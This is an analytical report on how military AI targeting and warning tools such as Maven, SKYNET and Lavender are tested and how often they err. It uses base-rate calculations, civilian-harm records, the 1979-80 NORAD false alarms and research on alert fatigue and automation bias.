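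Hegseth wants continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. That can expose faults quickly, but it means operators use the tool before anyone knows its error rate. His 30-day target would still leave time for silent running with some tools. To collect 3,000 cases in 30 days, a team needs 100 a day, which a tool that scans drone video could easily supply. In practice the team would have less than 30 days, because installing the model on classified networks takes up part of that time.

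The Pentagon has fewer independent people to judge the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapon systems work in the field. The order would cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and remove most of its 100 to 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant functions were slowing deployment (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025)).

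*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects of the staff cuts. The testing office's civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though the cuts were only one of several reasons. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, unfamiliar fields to cover, or both. They have an interest in saying so, but GAO also concluded that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight.

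On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the October 2024 US framework for AI in national security when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden-era memorandum "and associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* explains that the framework had banned some uses, singled out "high-impact" ones for extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

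Commentators disagree about how much protection the new memorandum offers. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects that it contains no comparable framework. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, views it more favourably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, with tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also sees a turn towards caution.

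The memorandum does commit agencies to rigorous testing, and Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for it. But EPIC is right that detail is missing. The memorandum sets no pass marks, so a commander cannot use it to decide which test results should stop a deployment. Officials must also review the methods before any publication, and parts may stay classified.

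Britain has a broader standing directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The version of 13 November 2024 applies to AI across defence, including decision-support tools. It requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The word "appropriate" does not specify how many people must check an output or how low the error rate must be. Britain's advantage over the United States is therefore its wider coverage, since a British officer cannot argue that a tool is exempt because it is not a weapon.

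### When a war will not wait

Critics of staged deployment can point to Ukraine. Russia invaded in February 2022. By May, after some early technical trouble, the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to pass the Ukrainians "points of interest", in effect the approximate locations of possible targets. Kraus reports that it passed 267 on its busiest day. A year of trials would have delayed that help when Ukraine badly needed it. Long stages can also make a tool obsolete. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the military's traditional method, in which each organisation finishes its part before the next begins, has produced digital systems that perform poorly and are out of date before anyone uses them.

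Silent running avoids much of this loss because staff go on finding and attacking targets as before, and the force gives up only what the tool would have added. A tool that produces 1,000 labels a day supplies 3,000 cases in three days. Checking them takes more effort. At five minutes each, they need 250 hours of work, or about three working days for ten analysts. Those analysts are scarce in wartime, which is a good reason to do the checking earlier. The American military had months to do it before the Iran campaign.

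How much a force loses by waiting depends on the tool. A pilot may die if the force withholds warnings of incoming fire, so a warning tool should move to alert-only use after a short silent period. A tool that proposes buildings as targets can usually run silently for weeks without the force losing much.

Rare threats are the hardest case. If a kind of attack occurs twice a month, collecting 300 real examples would take more than 12 years. The force then has to rely on simulations and past cases. It should keep full human review because it cannot show that the tool rarely misses an attack.

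## How many false positives do these tools produce, and whom do they harm?

When real threats are rare, most of a tool's alerts can be false even if the tool is very accurate. Suppose software screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are threats. It correctly flags 90% of the threats, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people. Only about 8% of the people it flags are threats.

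The share of real threats among everything a tool examines is the base rate, here one in a thousand. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of threats that the tool finds and *f* the share of harmless people it wrongly marks, the share of alerts that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to several invented cases.

| Real threats per million | Threats found | Harmless people wrongly marked | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
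|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 90% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Cutting false positives to a tenth of their original number raises the share of correct alerts from 8% to 47%, so more than half of the people flagged are still harmless. Achieving this without missing more threats requires a better tool, because raising the threshold on the old one also reduces the number of threats it finds, as in the third row.

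The last row shows the original tool in a place where half of what it examines is a real target, such as an armoured column, and 99% of its alerts are right. A force that tests software over a battlefield and then uses it over a city can therefore get far worse results from the same software.

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The tool in the first row classifies 99% of people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

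### SKYNET's error rates

Few agencies publish the numbers needed for this calculation. They are available for SKYNET, the National Security Agency (NSA) programme that scored phone users in Pakistan, because the agency's slides from June 2012 were leaked. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides.

The agency started with the phones of seven known al-Qaeda couriers and looked for similar behaviour among about 55 million others. To test its model, it withheld one courier at a time, trained the model on the rest and on random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one withheld. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of 100,000 random phones. The agency then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

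Across 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% would wrongly flag 99,000 phones, and a rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag 4,400. The number of real couriers is unknown. If there were 1,000, the model would have found 500 of them, and at the lower rate about 10% of its alerts would have been right. If there were only 100, about 1% would have been right.

The estimates are unreliable. A model that finds three of seven couriers might find anywhere from 10% to 82% of couriers in the long run. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the agency's methods were "ridiculously optimistic". He objected to how it trained and tested the model, because a model tested on its own training data looks more accurate than it is. Withholding the couriers from training one at a time answers part of this objection, but the slides do not show whether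 the agency also used separate sets of random phones for training and testing.

The agency also found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random selection of 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. So the model was detecting a real pattern. But surveillance shows only that someone had suspected the owner before, and there was no such evidence for the other 479 phones.

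The slides identify Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest scorer among people who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. One slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. Zaidan met militants to interview them, so his phone moved much as a courier's would. He was arguably a good lead to people in contact with al-Qaeda, but the movements that made him look like a member were part of his job as a reporter.

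Ars Technica suggested that the programme had mislabelled thousands of innocent people and possibly led to their deaths. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts the reply from Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who questioned whether the scores had been used in targeting decisions at all. The slides partly support Robbins, because the agency called its results preliminary and was looking for couriers. Intelligence services usually prefer to follow couriers, who may lead to someone more important.

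According to Just Security, the scores were probably one source among several, and Nadibaidze and colleagues take a similar view. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined the method or dropped it. We therefore cannot determine from the error rates how many people died, but they show that a list of this quality could safely serve only as a set of leads.

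Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's legal manual rejected that presumption at the time of the SKYNET dispute, though a 2023 revision moved towards it. An alert that is right one time in ten leaves a great deal of doubt, but an officer who sees it combined with other reports may not know how weak it was.

### Maven's published accuracy

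In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The first generation of models did even worse, detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain with an accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Katrina Manson's book.

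None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because none counts the lorries that the software mislabelled as tanks. The closest public figure still comes from Kraus, who said that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

The numbers are also old, and more recent claims are much more favourable. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's vision models for several years, says the programme's benefits include models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no rates (NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*). When the agency described its progress to The Cipher Brief, it cited a measure of speed, an 80% improvement in the delay before detections appear.

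Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, agrees that models can outperform people at detection. Pierson used to direct analysis at the NGA and wants the government to adopt computer vision faster, so the warning about targeting is more notable. An intelligence analyst can often work knowing only that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may have to tell a Russian T-72 from a T-90. Slow approval procedures can also prevent a model from being updated while the enemy changes its equipment.

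Today's models quite plausibly find vehicles in clear images better than analysts do, but a commander still could not work out from this how many of a day's proposed targets are wrong.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people, is the best-known case of a force relying on a single accuracy figure. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of them and judged that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists.

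Taken at face value, an error rate of 10% means 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. The larger problem is that staff could judge whether a name was correct only by checking it against the intelligence they had, which may have contained the same mistakes. Officers told +972 that the software sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that once belonged to a militant. The law also requires more than a link to Hamas before someone can be targeted. Just Security made the same objection to SKYNET, because membership of a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

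Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a fighter's brother. Officers also said the army often struck people at home and accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If so, a strike on one wrongly marked man could also kill his whole family.

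The Israeli military disputes this account and has denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and outsiders have no access to the sample, so the 90% figure is unverified.

According to later reporting, the confidence levels that commanders accepted were more to blame than the software. Commanders who run out of names can lower the threshold to get more, but the people they add will be identified with less certainty than those already on the list. A sample check made at the old threshold does not measure how accurately the added people were identified. A force that wants to rely on a 90% result would have to repeat the check every time it changed the threshold.

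Even less is public about Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day, whereas staff had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. He said the military attacked around half of Gospel's targets. The rest may have been errors or low priorities, or the strikes may have been postponed for other reasons, so the share not attacked is not an error rate either.

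### Somalia before and after Maven

Another approach is to count civilian deaths rather than examine the software's output. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, did this for Somalia with the monitoring group Airwars. The investigation compared strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The results come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the row on deaths per strike is calculated from them.

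| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

More frequent strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a gap that wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

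Other things had changed as well. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa until that June, told The Intercept that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that the command carried out strikes it would previously have rejected. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and the military used more contractors.

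The timing of the strikes helps to separate the two explanations. American forces carried out 14 strikes in 2016, about one a month under the old rules. Space War's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* gives Amnesty International's counts for the following years. There were 34 strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration, nearly four a month under the new rules, and 47 in 2018, still about four a month in Maven's first full year. Another 24 followed in the first two months of 2019, or 12 a month. The new rules therefore explain the first increase. The second came after both changes, and the timing cannot show which of them caused it, if either did.

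The loosened rules don't explain everything, because they were already in force for about nine months of the "before" period, when forces probably carried out a large part of its 64 strikes. A fair comparison would be between strikes with and without Maven in the same months, but the military keeps that information secret. Shabibi concedes that the role of AI is nearly impossible to establish from so few known cases.

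The counts have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data for the years before 2019, so the record-keeper changed partway through the "after" period. Airwars puts civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at between 91 and 167. The minimums for just these four years add up to 104, which is more than the 91 for the whole period, so the comparison probably includes strikes less firmly attributed to the United States.

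The analysis undermines the claim that Maven made strikes safer. Palantir told the investigators that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the share of strikes harming civilians in Somalia did not fall. It should have fallen if the software had greatly reduced mistakes there, unless something else pushed it up. However, the figures are weak evidence that Maven caused additional deaths.

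The military's own figures could not establish the false-positive rate. If a force records everyone it kills as an enemy, the rate it reports will always be close to zero. By 2019 US Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians in Somalia in a decade, a woman and a child whom it had first counted among five dead "terrorists". In August 2018 a strike on a vehicle killed four men, and the command again reported four dead terrorists. Its internal file, which The Intercept obtained, described only two of them as armed. Amnesty concluded that three were civilians, a businessman and two well-diggers. The command disputes Amnesty's account of its targeting standards. It is unknown whether Maven had any part in the strike.

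Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### The vehicle at Barisha

The strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, shows how a correct detection can become a false positive. Most surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected the vehicle, about 300 metres away, that human observers had missed.

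The survivor, 35-year-old Barakat, said he and the two friends who died, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, had been working at an olive press. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected his claim, then opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, an accuracy test would not record a mistake by the software, because it correctly detected a vehicle. People decided that the vehicle was a threat in the middle of a raid, with little time to learn who was inside. If Maven had not drawn attention to it, the three men might have got home. But if the vehicle had been carrying armed men coming to Baghdadi's aid, missing it could have led to the deaths of the soldiers at the compound.

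Tests of object recognition also don't detect mistakes about who uses a building such as the school in Minab, where a strike killed at least 168 people, according to officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). To know its real rate of false positives, a force has to find out after a strike who was in the car or the building.

### Checkpoints and watchlists

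Most false positives do not end in a strike. Suppose a checkpoint uses face recognition on 10,000 people a day, five of them wanted. If the software recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, soldiers will stop four or five wanted people and about ten innocent ones each day. Most of the ten will lose an hour. Some may be detained for weeks if the soldiers trust the match more than the person's papers, and a driver who panics may be in danger from the soldiers.

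Errors on a watchlist can last much longer, because people often don't know they are on it. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, went to court because he believed the United States was trying to kill him. SPYSCAPE reports that the government invoked state secrets and a judge dismissed the case. An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the American no-fly list by filling in a form wrongly. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in 2005, and a court did not rule in her favour until 2014. That was a human error, but a model that adds names by the thousand could produce many more such cases than courts could hear.

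Surveillance does less harm to each person but affects more people, and its errors can spread. The NSA improved SKYNET's results by training it on phone numbers from earlier reports about couriers. If one of those reports was wrong about someone, the model learned to look for people like him. The NSA then counted it as a success when the model gave high rankings to phones that analysts had already placed under surveillance. A mistaken suspicion could therefore help create new suspects and also count as evidence that the model worked.

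False alerts also take up the time of the analysts who check them. At half an hour each, the 9,990 false alerts in the first example would take one analyst about three years.

### What a missed threat costs

The tool in that example also misses 100 real threats. Raising its threshold until it behaves like the one in the third row would spare about 9,000 harmless people from an alert but miss 300 more threats. Which threshold is better depends on what follows an alert. The lower one is clearly better if an analyst then looks at a second photograph, since the 9,000 lose very little, but it is indefensible if aircraft then attack.

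The military case for accepting some false positives is that enemies who are missed may go on to kill people. General Stephen Townsend, nominated in 2019 to head Africa Command, told the Senate that air strikes had put pressure on al-Shabab's bomb-makers, and that car bombings in Mogadishu had fallen by a third in 2018. Each of those bombs could have killed dozens of people. His figure does not show how much of the fall was due to the strikes, let alone to software, but the people an undetected bomber kills are mostly civilians too.

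People working without these tools also produce false positives and misses. In September 2016, more than a year before Maven reached Somalia, an American strike there killed up to 22 fighters from friendly forces. A fair evaluation should therefore compare analysts with and without the tool, and count misses as well as wrongful deaths. Misses are harder to count because a force may learn about a launcher it overlooked only when the launcher fires, and may never learn about the ones that drove away.

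## Does it help if the tool may only raise alerts?

Limiting a tool to raising alerts reduces the harm from its mistakes if staff have time to check each alert and can consult evidence the tool did not use. American nuclear warning centres met both conditions in 1979 and 1980, when their computers displayed Soviet missiles that did not exist. The limit protects much less against threats the tool misses, because people tend not to look where no alert appears.

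### From score to alert

In alert-only use, an analyst investigates everything that scores above the tool's threshold, so the threshold also determines the staff's workload.

The figures below are invented. They are for a tool that scores 10,000 vehicles a day from 0 to 100 on how closely each resembles a missile launcher. Twenty of the 10,000 are launchers, and an analyst needs ten minutes per alert.

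| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 hours |
| 70 | 16 | 4 | 200 | 36 hours |
| 50 | 19 | 1 | 1,500 | 253 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 adds 30 false alarms for each extra launcher detected, and lowering it further to 50 adds more than 430 for each.

Suppose the headquarters has six analysts who can spend a combined 48 hours a day checking alerts. At a threshold of 70, they check every alert and find 16 launchers. At the more sensitive threshold of 50, they get through less than a fifth of the alerts and, if they take them in random order, find only about four launchers. Checking the highest scores first would bring the number back to at least 16, but the tool would then be ranking cases, which alert-only use excludes. A force that wants to keep to alerts therefore has to choose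 a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can check.

### Alerts that propose and alerts that restrain

Some alerts, such as "this vehicle may be a launcher", can prompt action. Others, such as "this record is five years old" and "this may be a school", are reasons for restraint. If an analyst believes a false alert about a launcher, people in a farm truck may die, whereas believing a false alert about a school leads staff to recheck a sound target and perhaps postpone an attack.

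Suppose a headquarters plans 1,000 strikes, ten of them on the wrong building, and a tool warns about eight of those ten and about 100 valid targets. If each recheck takes an hour, staff spend 108 hours and can prevent up to eight wrongful strikes. If a tool instead proposed 100 harmless buildings as targets, only the staff's checks would protect the people inside. A force can therefore accept many more false alarms from a tool that warns against strikes than from one that proposes targets, and can set a lower threshold for warnings.

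Holding back can still do harm when a launcher is about to fire. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of medical studies, mentions an alert that came close to blocking doctors' orders outright and caused clinically important delays in treatment. An officer needs a quick way to override such an alert, for example by recording a reason.

The consequences of a miss also differ. If a tool fails to warn about a school, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the tool, unless staff have stopped doing their own check because they expect a warning.

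### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A warning of nuclear attack can lead to nuclear retaliation, so even rare false alarms matter. The United States detected launches with infrared satellites, which sense a rocket's heat, and with ground radars, which track the missile itself. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, analysed the data and sent the results to other command posts. The sensors had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the staff. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), calls this balance "a continuing problem".

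Staff checked warnings in up to three steps. Duty officers at the command posts first held a missile display conference to judge whether an indication was real. If it might be, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these numbers:

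| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences, about 12 a day in 1980, dealt with harmless signals and changes to the sensors. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. One threat assessment conference was called after a radar misread a falling rocket body. Another was called after the Soviet Union launched real missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Computer errors caused the other two threat assessment conferences.

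On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Software that simulated an attack in order to test the computers had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects press reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. They dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, according to Defence Secretary Harold Brown's account in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives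 eight minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

A faulty chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts an attack message with zeros where the missile counts would go. The chip began to replace some zeros with twos. On 28 May one display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

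At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. Its staff called NORAD, which saw none. They still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, because aircraft on the ground would have had very little time to escape. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first false figure, the same display showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. By then all the command posts believed the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew this, but calling it automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false figure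 (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

NORAD then changed its software to catch the error. On 6 June it ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, but the error got past the new check and bomber crews started their engines again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. There were probably only four, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says staff contained the alarm below that level.

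### Why the checks worked

The satellites and the newest radars sent their data straight to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. A fault in those computers could not change the direct displays, so officers could check the computers' figures against them. The false figures also changed at random and differed between command posts, which would not have happened in a real attack. The first precautions, such as starting engines, were also reversible.

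The 1980 alarms led to stricter rules. Strategic Air Command's duty officer previously had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data the command received directly. NORAD also changed the format of its line-test messages so that they no longer looked like messages about missiles. To address the 1979 problem, it set up a separate test site for $16 million.

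Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But the National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, who argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm, or if relations had been worse. Brown worried instead that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real alarm.

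Time was also short. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was one minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates that night to November 1979, though the hour and the missile counts fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. Faster software would not necessarily have given Brzezinski more time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that verifying an AI system's warning of a nuclear launch could use up all the time the system saves.

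Targeting staff often have no equally independent way to check who uses a building. If the tool and the reviewer rely on the same old record, their agreement does not show that the record is still correct. An alert about the record's age, the sort of warning at issue in the Minab school strike, at least gives the reviewer a reason to look for another source.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many useless alerts may start to dismiss the useful ones as well. Researchers have studied this effect, called alert fatigue, in medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of these warnings (55% to 96% in individual studies). *Override rate of drug-drug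 interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated 90%.

Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed studies in which experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists rechecked some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those. One type of drug combination accounted for half of all the warnings, so the hospital could have prevented many of them by refining one rule.

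High override rates therefore do not prove alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A headquarters could record this baseline when it first turns the alerts on.

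The number of alerts seems to matter. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and they accepted fewer when more were repeats about the same patient. The study found no sign that clinicians responded less to new reminders over time, which suggests that cutting repeats would help more than redesigning old alerts to look new. But it was observational, so other differences between practices may explain part of the result.

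The same clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders, which proposed care such as a vaccine or a test, but less than 1% of the drug warnings, which were meant to make them hold back. The comparison is rough because many of the drug warnings were probably irrelevant. Still, it suggests that people may also dismiss alerts such as "this may be a school", which, like the drug warnings, reach them after they have chosen to act.

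The percentages do not apply to targeting, where staff usually know less about each case than a doctor does and may never learn the outcome. The medical studies also provide little evidence about alerts that nominate targets to staff who are looking for them, where the greater danger may be that people accept too many. But people in both fields probably respond similarly to large numbers of poor alerts. Some nurses disabled the alarms of wearable monitors, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, much as special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven.

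### The cases without an alert

The main objection to alert-only use is that alerts direct analysts' attention, so cases without an alert go unexamined. An analyst with 216 alerts to check has little reason to look at the other 9,784 vehicles. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. Amoroso and colleagues connect the problem to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people base their judgements on the information in front of them and treat the rest as if it did not exist.

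A force can require staff to check some of those vehicles at random. In the invented example, with the threshold at 70, the six analysts have 12 hours a day left over. If they spend ten of those hours checking 60 random vehicles, they will find a missed launcher about every six weeks. Random checks can therefore show that a tool misses a large share of common objects, but they are slow to reveal rare misses and catch few of them in time.

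Checking vehicles that scored just below the threshold is more productive. About 1,300 vehicles score between 50 and 70, including three of the four missed launchers, so 60 checks a day in that group would find one about once a week. These checks would never find the fourth, which might be a launcher under a net that the model scores as a bush. A sensible plan would split the hours between vehicles just below the threshold and cases chosen at random.

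Other designs test the analysts as well as the tool. Supervisors can insert old footage of a launcher without an alert and see whether anyone notices it. Comparing teams with and without the tool, as in the Swedish screening trial, would show whether alerts make analysts overlook launchers that teams without the tool find. Analysts can also record their own judgement before the alert appears, as in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, but this takes time and helps only with scenes they were going to watch anyway.

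When alerts urge restraint, staff may read the absence of an alert as clearance. If no warning about a school appears, the software may have compared the building with a current list of schools and found no match, or it may have had no list for that town. The display should show which of these happened and give the date of the list, just as NORAD had to distinguish confirmation that the line worked from a report of no missiles.

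## How do people treat a machine's advice under time pressure?

People sometimes accept a machine's wrong advice and sometimes reject its right advice. In an experiment on identifying aircraft, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, but the researchers could not show that training caused the difference. Experiments have revealed little about how a shorter deadline affects people's response to advice.

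Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an analyst confirms a farm truck as a launcher because the software labelled it as one, and an error of omission when the analyst overlooks a launcher that the software did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right.

Following a machine's advice is not a bias in itself. Suppose an analyst correctly sorts 70% of aircraft into friend or enemy, a tool correctly sorts 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 34% of the aircraft, and the tool will be right in 79% of those cases, so the analyst should usually accept its answer. If the tool correctly sorts only 50% of aircraft, it will be right in 30% of the disagreements, and the analyst should usually keep their own answer. In practice, the analyst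 may not know how accurate the tool is.

A better tool can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### Nine thousand adults identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft in ten further rounds. In most of these rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice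 was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice differed from their initial answer in about half of those rounds, so they changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements.

People's readiness to switch to the AI's answer varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, with people who know nothing about AI being wary of it, those who know a little expecting too much, and those who know more recognising its limits. The differences are modest, however, and few participants were at the top of the scale, with only 25 answering both knowledge questions correctly.

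Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Participants who failed every practice round changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Many of the changes may have been reasonable, since someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

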